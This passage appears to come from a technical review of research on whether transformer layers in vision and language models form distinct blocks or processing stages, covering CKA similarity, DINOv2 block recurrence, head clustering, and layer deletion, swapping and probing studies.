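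Blocks appeared in every training run of the large networks, but their size and position varied with the random seed. Only the layers outside the block resembled their counterparts in other runs. In one 110-layer network, the block's outline hardly changed after the first 20 of 300 passes through the data, but the images responsible for it kept changing long afterwards. Two matrices with the same blocks can therefore reflect different information.

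The blocks also depended on the test images. Networks trained on everyday photographs kept their blocks when tested on slightly corrupted photographs, but produced a very different matrix when tested on scans of human tissue.

Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the blocks, as did training on smaller batches. A training penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20 per cent of the variance eliminated them without reducing accuracy. The accuracy of a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, rose from 74.1 to 75.1 per cent.

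Other work points to the same weakness in CKA. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA misses changes outside the ten largest principal components. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of similarities, so the possible error depends on the number of outliers, not how extreme they are. Linear CKA is still arguably the most popular measure, according to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025).

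*Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses CKA blocks, computed from a small set of images, to choose which layers of a model's image component to run repeatedly. A few dominant images could distort such blocks, but the paper also checks its choice by trying other sequences of consecutive layers.

### An analogy with the first token

The first token in a language model may affect similarity scores in the same way as the dominant images. One or a few items with extreme values can almost determine the score, and recomputing it without them tests whether they do. Nobody has reported this test for the four groups in Qwen3-14B.

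This is only an analogy, since ResNets have no attention weights. Dominant images are also specific inputs that differ between training runs, so a researcher can leave them out of a test set. But every text has a first token, so averaging over more texts does not remove its influence.

### Dividing DINOv2 into blocks

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) asked whether the layers in a block perform the same operation. They proposed that a few layers, each applied several times in a row, could reproduce the whole computation of a vision transformer. Their main test used the base version of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabelled images. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

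The researchers ran 10,000 ImageNet images through the model. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in the two layers. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a few images with long vectors cannot dominate the resulting similarity matrix, as they can with CKA.

They then looked for the best division into k runs of consecutive layers, a task they describe as a max-cut problem. The score of a block from layer i to layer j, with n layers, is its average similarity:

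g(i, j) = (1/n²) Σₚ Σ_q S(p, q), with p and q running from i to j

A dynamic program finds the division with the highest total score. As with Kascade, the researchers set the number of blocks, and each block must consist of consecutive layers.

Next, they trained one new layer for each block and applied it as many times as the block had layers. The new layers had to reproduce DINOv2's vectors after every layer. The table shows how well the resulting models, called Raptor, performed on three tasks. Segmentation means labelling the regions of an image, and higher scores are better. Depth estimation means judging how far away things are, and lower errors are better.

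| Model | Layers in each block | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 0–6, 7–11 | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 0–6, 7–9, 10–11 | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 0–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–11 | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, base | – | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2, small | – | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

With two blocks, Raptor keeps 96 per cent of the original accuracy on ImageNet, but the error rate rises by about a fifth, from 15.5 to 18.8 per cent. The losses are larger on the two tasks that require detail about parts of an image, where even four blocks do worse than the small version of DINOv2.

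*Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the replacement on CIFAR-100 and got similar results. Accuracy was 89.0 per cent with two blocks and 90.9 per cent with four, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original model.

A small extra network in Raptor receives the current depth and rescales the repeated layer's outputs, so the layer doesn't do exactly the same thing each time. When Jacobs and colleagues added the parts of their method one by one to the three-block version, this network raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent, so most of the accuracy doesn't seem to depend on it.

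### How firm are the boundaries?

The boundary after layer 6 appears in all three divisions, and the boundary after layer 9 appears in two. The algorithm computes each division separately, so the recurrence of the boundary after layer 6 is some evidence that similarity drops more there than after most other layers.

A stack without real groups might give a similar division, depending on how the researchers computed the score. Suppose similarity is multiplied by 0.9 for each layer of distance. A block of one layer scores 1, because a layer is identical to itself, so under the printed formula, splitting off one layer at the end gives a total of 1.71, while two blocks of six give 1.65. If the researchers used that formula, this steady decline would not produce their division into seven and five layers. But they also call the score a weighted mean. If they weighted each block by its size, the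 same decline would give two blocks of six, which is close to what they found.

Jacobs and colleagues also compared their divisions with random ones. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, they drew ten random divisions into consecutive blocks and trained replacements for the blocks in each. Their division often gave an accuracy more than one standard deviation above the random average. This is only moderate evidence for their boundaries, because about one random division in six would also do that well if the random results follow a bell curve.

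### Stochastic depth and untrained networks

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether stochastic depth, a common training method, promotes the blocks. The method skips each layer with a fixed probability during training, so each layer sometimes receives input from an earlier layer than usual. They trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-100 with probabilities from 0 to 0.9 and excluded the three highest because training went wrong. As the probability rose, the layers became more alike, and repeated layers reproduced their vectors more accurately. The architecture was the same throughout, so training affects how similar the layers are.

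However, repeated layers reproduced the vectors of untrained vision transformers even better than those of trained ones. An untrained network has no learned stages, so a successful replacement doesn't show that the layers of a block learned the same operation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the blocks come partly from training and partly from the architecture, in which every layer adds to the residual stream. The comparison with random divisions is better evidence for learned boundaries because it tests every division on the same trained network.

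In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) report blocks of layers in DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and DeiT-III, which was trained with labels. They argue that repetition is too specific an explanation and attribute the blocks to small updates. If each layer adds little to the residual stream, its output resembles those of its neighbours, whatever it adds.

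For example, suppose a token's vector has length 10 before layer 0, and every layer adds something at right angles to all that came before. Layer 3 adds a vector of length 15, and the other five layers each add one of length 3. The cosine similarities between the layers' outputs are then:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
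| 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

The table has two sharp blocks, layers 0 to 2 and layers 3 to 5, although no two layers' updates have anything in common. A single large update creates the boundary between the blocks.

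Tomar and colleagues also replaced each block with one layer applied only once. They report that the shortened models remained competitive on photographs at half the depth and matched or beat the originals on several tasks with tissue images. If one pass through a single layer can replace a whole block, the block's layers need not be repeating a shared operation. As with Raptor, though, the new layers had extra training, so they may reach the same result in a different way.

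Tomar and colleagues limit how much the first and last layers of a block may differ and then look for the fewest blocks that meet that limit, so a stricter limit gives more blocks.

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, went further and trained models that consist of a single layer applied 12 or 24 times. They did not use stochastic depth. Each model had an ordinary counterpart with the same vector size, number of steps and training method:

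| Size | Entries per token vector | Steps | Ordinary model (%) | One repeated layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 12 | 78.2 | 68.1 |
| Base | 768 | 12 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| Large | 1,024 | 24 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

The two larger models lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet, so a vision transformer can perform well even when all its layers share the same weights. However, these models were trained from the start with a single repeated layer, so their results don't show that one repeated layer could reproduce DINOv2.

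The base model still developed something like stages. Its attention was best at finding the main object around the middle of the 12 steps, while its classification accuracy stayed low until about the sixth step and then rose sharply. Every step used the same weights, so the differences between steps must come from the changing vectors that the layer received. Stages in an ordinary model could likewise depend partly on the vectors each layer receives, as well as on its weights.

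### Attention in deep vision transformers

Fewer studies of image models compare attention itself. *DeepViT* (2021) measured the cosine similarity of attention maps between layers and found that the maps became very similar in the deeper layers, which it calls attention collapse. *MaiT* (2022) found the highest similarity among the last eight layers of a 36-layer version of DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, with an average of 0.75. Using masks to limit which patches some heads can attend to lowered this average to 0.65, which is still high but shows that the model's design affects how similar these layers are.

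Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in a vision transformer, but their result is not directly comparable with that of *MaiT* because they compared the best-matching heads, while *MaiT* compared heads in the same position.

### Clustering the heads of DINOv2

Książek and colleagues grouped individual heads instead of whole layers. They studied the small and base versions of DINOv2, which have 12 layers each and a total of 72 and 144 heads, respectively. For each head and image, they recorded the largest attention weight that the class token gave to any patch. The class token is an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. Each head therefore had a list of numbers, one for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They correlated these lists between heads, then repeated the procedure with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100.

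This measure shows on which images a head concentrates its attention, but not on which patches. Suppose one head attends to a bird and another to the sky behind it. Their correlation is high if both have a sharp peak on the same images and spread their attention on the others, even though they never attend to the same patch.

Książek and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which treats the correlations as links of different strengths between heads and separates the heads where the links are weak. Like Ward's method, it ignores the order of the layers. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 10.

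On both datasets, the last two or three layers separated from the rest. In the small model, nearly all heads in layers 10 and 11 formed a cluster with some heads from layers 8 and 9. In the base model, the cluster consisted mainly of heads from layers 9 to 11. On CIFAR-100, it contained no heads from layers 0 to 8, but on ImageNet it included a few from layers 6 to 8. Some heads in the last layers also fell into the cluster of the lower layers, and grouping by whole layers hides such exceptions.

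With three clusters, the base model's third cluster contained some of the heads in the last three layers on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet its heads were scattered throughout the model. The last layers therefore separate fairly consistently, but the finer groups depend on the images.

Two measures of cluster quality show how weak the groups are. The silhouette of a head is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score of 0.1 means that a head is only 10 per cent closer to its own cluster. The second measure, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them, and lower values are better.

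| Images | Model | Silhouettes for 2 to 10 clusters | Best number by silhouette | Best number by Davies–Bouldin index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Small | 0.115–0.140 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet | Base | 0.067–0.082 | 2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 0.071–0.103 | 7 or 8 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Base | 0.073–0.109 | 9 | 2 |

The silhouette scores are low for every number of clusters, and the two measures agree in only one row, so Książek and colleagues describe the clusters as tendencies rather than sharp groups. When they placed the heads on a two-dimensional map, the average position generally moved smoothly from layer to layer, which also suggests gradual change.

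Correlating peaks may make the groups less distinct. According to *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), many heads in lower layers keep the same pattern on every image, while heads in higher layers adapt to the content. When a head's pattern hardly changes, neither does its peak, and because correlation ignores scale, the result for that head depends on tiny fluctuations.

Książek and colleagues consider their clusters consistent with the blocks that Jacobs and colleagues found, but the match is only partial. Jacobs and colleagues place the main boundary after layer 6, where the heads show no clear break. The cluster of late heads fits the boundary after layer 9 better, although in the base model the cluster begins one layer earlier.

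The two studies also used different versions of DINOv2. Jacobs and colleagues used one with registers, which are extra tokens that can hold general information the model would otherwise store in some of the patches. Książek and colleagues clustered the heads of the version without registers. Their other results show that registers can change what a head does. They call a head a "router" when one or a few patches stand out sharply from all the others. Head 2 of layer 7 in the base model fits this description on 97.5 per cent of images when the model has registers, but on 0.01 per cent when it doesn't. Clustering the heads of the version with registers would allow a fairer comparison of the boundaries.

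## Whether the groups do different work: deleting, swapping and probing layers

Layers with similar attention patterns can still do different work. Researchers study what layers contribute by deleting or reordering them and measuring how much performance drops, or by examining what information the residual stream contains at each depth. Several teams have used such tests to divide the stack into two, three or four stages. Both these stages and the attention-based groups separate the lowest layers from the rest. The tests also suggest a change near the middle of the stack and another near the end, which the attention-based groups often lack.

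### Deleting one layer or swapping two

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream bypassed that layer unchanged. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They did not retrain the models after either change.

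Models with deleted or swapped layers kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions for the next token. This range evidently excludes layer 0, because deleting or swapping that layer ruined the predictions of every model, whatever its size. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. In some models, swapping the last two layers did about as much harm as altering layer 0, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

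Lad and colleagues regard layer 0 as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without it, the other layers receive input unlike any in training. Deleting layer 0 may also change the attention of every layer above it, because the sinks in LLaMA3-8B depend on it.

Deletion is also an imperfect measure of what a layer does by itself. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. Suppose one layer adds 5 to an entry of the residual stream and the next subtracts 3, for a net change of 2. If the second layer still subtracts 3 after a researcher deletes the first, the net change becomes −3, and part of the damage comes from the second layer's now unneeded correction.

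### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Lowest layers | Combining tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about half of the depth | Building features such as a word's meaning in context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about half of the depth | Turning these features into likely next tokens |
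| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last 10 per cent | Suppressing unlikely tokens and features no longer needed |

The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the last stage residual calibration.

The evidence for detokenization comes partly from attention. Heads in the lower layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token. When the last four tokens form a word, the final one attends most strongly to the first of the four, which doesn't happen when the four tokens are unrelated.

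Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found independent support in the trained weights of GPT-2, without running any text through the model. The input to layer 0 is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. If W combines a head's query and key weights, and one leaves out normalization and the terms that depend only on token j, the attention score is

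(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ

The term eᵢWeⱼ depends only on which two tokens are involved. For the token "iens", it is highest for "sap" in heads 4 and 7, which would help the model assemble "sapiens". The position terms favour nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues also scored how well each head's token term picks out tokens that belong together, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, but four of the 12 heads scored below 0.5, so only some heads in this layer seem suited to the task.

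In GPT-2, layer 0 already combines information from several tokens. This corrects a detail in the four-stage account, which describes layer 0 as a function of the current token only.

To study the feature engineering stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a layer's vectors as input, to predict whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked around the middle layers at only a little over 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

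*Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes another study that points to a distinct middle phase. Emily Cheng and colleagues estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the variation in a layer's vectors. In five models, this number peaked in the middle layers, where information about grammar and meaning also became easier to read. The peak was absent in untrained models and on random text, so this phase depends on both training and input.

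To locate prediction ensembling, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. From about the middle layer onward, these early predictions became more certain and closer to the final one. The method relies on lower layers encoding predictions the same way as the last layer, so readings in the lower half could be uncertain partly because the lens works poorly there.

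The researchers also looked for prediction neurons, units in the feed-forward step that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower them. They identified both kinds from the trained weights alone, so the neurons' positions don't depend on the input text. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak at about 85 per cent of the depth and become rarer in the last 10 per cent, where suppression neurons outnumber them.

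Running each of five consecutive layers twice made the final predictions more certain when the layers came from the upper half, which is further evidence for sharpening. The output of the feed-forward step was also largest near the end of all 16 models. But the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a larger output may not change it by a larger proportion.

Lad and colleagues inferred the stages from these trends and earlier research, without using a clustering algorithm to place the boundaries. They call the boundaries approximate and note that several stages may occur in one layer. Their CKA matrices show blocks of similar layers. The first token's massive activation cannot have produced these blocks directly, because the researchers used only the last token of each text. The best evidence for a boundary at a particular depth comes from the swapping experiments. Up to about halfway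 through Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, a feed-forward step that ran one place early produced output much like that of the step it had replaced, but in later layers the two outputs had little in common.

### Reordering the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered many layers at once, using a block centred on the middle of the stack and gradually widening it. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along an assembly line, each adding a few strokes. Their main tests used Llama2-7B, with 32 layers, and BERT-large, with 24. They did not retrain Llama2-7B, but the standard tests for BERT include some fine-tuning.

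Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer did the most damage. The next most harmful changes, in decreasing order of damage, were skipping the block, running its layers in parallel on the same input and averaging the results, reversing the order of the layers, and shuffling them. Running the layers in parallel three times over did the least damage.

Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent information in the same way but perform different functions. Their results support this well, because running these layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them. If each layer could use input only from the layer that normally precedes it, shuffling should have been no better than skipping.

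The failure of the copied layer is harder to interpret, because it could happen even if the original layers had similar functions. If the centre layer adds nearly the same vector each time it runs, nine copies push the residual stream about nine times as far in one direction as a single copy would, which could do great damage. Jacobs and colleagues replaced blocks of DINOv2 with repeated layers with a much smaller loss in performance, but they trained those layers for the purpose.

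The benefit of repeating the parallel layers may also have a simple explanation. If m layers receive the same vector x, and layer i would add fᵢ(x), the average of their results is

x + (1/m) Σ fᵢ(x)

With ten layers, the combined change is a tenth of the sum of their individual changes, so running the group ten times would restore roughly the full amount. Sun and colleagues did find that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, except when they ran nearly all the layers in parallel. They suggest instead that some layers contribute only after others have put the input into a suitable form, and both explanations could be partly right.

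Reordering the layers reduced accuracy most steeply on mathematics problems and science questions, and less on common-sense tasks. The middle layers are therefore only partly interchangeable, although their vectors look very similar.

### From single words to analogies

Researchers often describe language models as processing grammar in the lower layers, then meaning in the middle layers and broader context in the top layers. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) tested part of this idea by training probes on a small and a large Llama model. The probes had to recognize properties of single items (such as whether an apple is edible), relations between two items, and analogies involving four.

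In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the information was easiest to read at these depths:

| Information | Layers in the paper's numbering | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of one item | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Relations between two items | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Analogies between four items | 10–15 | 36–54% |

The order fits a gradual progression from simple to more abstract information, but the ranges for relations and analogies overlap. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. The second peak lies at 31 to 41 per cent of the depth, close to where the small model represents relations, so the large model mainly adds an earlier peak.

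Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but a comparison of only two models can't separate size from other differences. For example, the large model was post-trained as an assistant, which could also have affected its layers.

The evidence that grammar comes first is weak, and Bogdan calls the grammar results inconclusive. In the small model, probes for past, present and future tense did best at layers 3 to 5, and probes for grammatical errors did best at layers 3 and 4. But probes got better at telling simple from perfect tenses up to layer 14 and stayed that good through the top layer.

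The position of a peak also depended on the text. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the items and probed the last word, information about the items was clearest in higher layers than before. The same information can therefore be easiest to read at different depths for different tokens, so it is hard to assign to one stage.

In the upper half of the large model, neighbouring layers alternated between strong and weak signals in their attention output. Changes in probe accuracy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.33 with the change that followed. This alone isn't strong evidence of alternation, because pure noise would give about −0.5. Stronger evidence is that the rises and falls tended to occur at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.06 in the small model. Neighbouring layers with similar attention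 weights might therefore add different information.

Probes can show that a layer's vectors contain some information, but not that the model uses it at that layer. The information may remain in the residual stream after an earlier layer has added it.

### Three phases from internal vectors

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, divided models into feature extraction, compression and specialization. They ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. For each layer, they estimated the matrix T that best turns its input vectors into its output vectors:

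Hᵢ₊₁ ≈ HᵢTᵢ

Hᵢ contains the vectors at layer i after subtracting their mean. The researchers counted how many directions T preserves strongly, a number called the effective rank. In the three models that generate text from left to right, the effective rank fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, while in RoBERTa it stayed high throughout.

A layer can have a low effective rank without discarding information. Effective rank counts the singular values of T (the strengths with which it transmits different directions) that exceed a set fraction of the largest one. A single direction that grows very strong therefore lowers the count even if the others are unchanged, much as one long vector lowers the entropy in the mix-compress-refine theory.

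Fu and colleagues identified the three phases from blocks in CKA matrices. The boundaries are therefore based on data, but the description of the method includes no rule for choosing the number of phases or the exact layer where each one ends.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, instead began with the hypothesis that lower layers convert a question into abstract concepts, middle layers reason about them, and higher layers put the answer into words. They tested the hypothesis with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on three logic datasets and one mathematics dataset, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi.

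The researchers compared the last token's vectors at each layer for pairs of questions. For the same question in two languages, cosine similarity rose in the lower layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the top. For different questions in the same language, it fell and later rose again. The pattern held in both models and on all four datasets.

This is good evidence that the middle layers represent a question's content with less dependence on its language. It does not show that reasoning takes place only there, because similarity measures what two vectors share, not which layer computed the answer. The number of stages was also fixed at three in advance, and an automatic procedure used the data only to place the boundaries between them for each model and task.

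Shao and colleagues further divide the reasoning layers into active and idle ones. They call a layer idle when its vectors are more than 95 per cent similar to its neighbour's, as in layers 23 to 28 of one model in the paper's numbering. But small changes can add up across layers. If six layers in a row each produce vectors with a similarity of 0.95 to the previous layer's, and each change is at right angles to everything before it, the similarity across all six is only 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.

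### A small change can have a large effect

Other researchers have also treated layers that change their input little as unimportant. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) chose a block of layers to remove based on the similarity between the block's input and output, then repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this similarity predicts the damage from removing a layer.

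They measured how much a layer changes its input by

1 − cos(input, output)

and how important it is for a task by

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with all layers − chance)

If the full model scores 80 per cent on a task where guessing gives 20 per cent, and removing a layer lowers the score to 50 per cent, the layer's importance is 0.5.

The researchers removed each of 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and tested them on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers because these were clearly important and would have distorted the comparison. The strength of the correlation between the cosine measure and the loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo, so the measure explains about 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variation in that loss.

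Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by each measure and found that the ranks differed in 93.8 per cent of cases. Many of the differences were small, and an exact match among 28 layers is a strict test, but random rankings would differ only slightly more often, in 96.4 per cent of cases.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest exception. It changes its input very little, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66 per cent and left the model no better than guessing on a set of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change.

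Suppose a layer receives the vector (100, 0, 0) and changes it to (100, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between input and output is 0.99995, so the layer appears almost irrelevant. But if a later layer multiplies the second entry by 1,000 and the model's answer depends on whether the result exceeds 500, removing the first layer changes the answer. Another layer might add 100 to the third entry, which lowers the similarity to about 0.71 but has no effect if nothing uses that entry.

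The researchers proved that, for any dataset of distinct inputs and any positive score ε on the cosine measure, however small, one can construct a transformer whose least-changing layer has exactly that score. Removing that layer cuts the model's accuracy from 100 per cent to 0. The proof establishes only that such models can exist, but layer 16 of OLMo suggests that a milder version occurs in practice. The amplification that creates massive activations is another plausible way for a low-scoring layer to be important.

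A layer's importance also varies by task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41 per cent on mathematics instructions but by about 1 per cent on coding ones. A layer that can be removed with little effect on one dataset may therefore be necessary on another.

This finding concerns the vectors before and after a single layer, not the attention patterns of different layers. It still matters for grouping because small changes from layer to layer produce blocks of similar vectors, and such a block can contain a layer that is essential to the model.

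### When tokens stop needing one another

Two other studies examined how far through its layers a model needs information from other tokens. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes an experiment that replaces the internal vectors of some tokens with those from another prompt. In a question about the capital of Italy, the model still answered "Rome" when the vectors for "Italy" were replaced with those for "France" in the top third of the layers. Replacing them in earlier layers changed the answer to "Paris". The result suggests that the model first gathers information from other tokens and then mostly processes it within each token.

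In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed attention's contribution from the surrounding text in every layer from a chosen layer to the top. In a GPT-style model, predictions generally changed less when the suppression began at a higher layer. Nishikawa et al. interpret this as a transition from combining information across the text to refining each token separately, with the feed-forward steps more important after the transition.

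Part of the trend follows from the design of the experiment. In a model with 12 layers, suppressing attention from layer 2 onward affects ten layers, while starting at layer 10 affects only two. The effect would probably shrink as the starting layer rises even if every layer's attention were equally useful. Suppressing attention in a fixed number of layers at different depths would avoid this. Mu and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the attention of two layers at a time in LLaMA3-8B, and using equal weights did little harm in the higher layers.

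Nishikawa and colleagues treat their division into two parts as coarse and do not identify a boundary layer. Tokens in the same prompt responded differently to the suppression, so a single boundary for the whole text might be misleading.

### Comparison with the attention boundaries

The two methods can be compared most directly on Llama2-13B. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of its internal vectors and described four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle group, and the last layer or two. Rajabzadeh and colleagues found unusual attention patterns in layers 0 to 3 and layer 39. Both methods give a boundary after layer 3, and their boundaries near the top are almost the same. In Llama2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw two distinct layers at the end, but only the second of these, layer 31, had unusual attention patterns.

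This agreement may partly reflect a shared cause. The massive activation in Llama2-13B begins and ends near the same boundaries. It affects attention, and it could also dominate the similarity of the vectors if the calculation joins all the tokens of a text into one long vector. Skipping and swapping layers gives separate evidence that the ends of the stack differ in function. In Llama2-7B, the layers that could be skipped or swapped with little harm were mostly those with similar vectors.

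The methods' results differ more for the upper half. The four stages would have one boundary near layer 20 and another near layer 36 in the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. Sorokoletova and colleagues found neither boundary and grouped layers 7 to 39 together. That group would include most of feature engineering and all of prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Much of the evidence for the two upper stages comes from feed-forward neurons and predictions read out of the residual stream. A layer's attention weights don't show what its feed-forward step does, so two layers can attend to the same tokens while one promotes likely words and the other suppresses unlikely ones.

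Layer 39 of Qwen3-14B could likewise have a special role in producing the output and still attend like the middle layers, because the model cancels its massive activation too late to affect that layer's attention weights.

None of these experiments used Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear whether its lower boundaries separate layers with different functions. Researchers could swap layers 6 and 7, on either side of a boundary, and compare the damage with that caused by swapping layers 5 and 6 or layers 7 and 8. If the swap across the boundary did much more damage, that would suggest the boundary marks a change in function, especially if the result held when the first token's massive activation was left intact.
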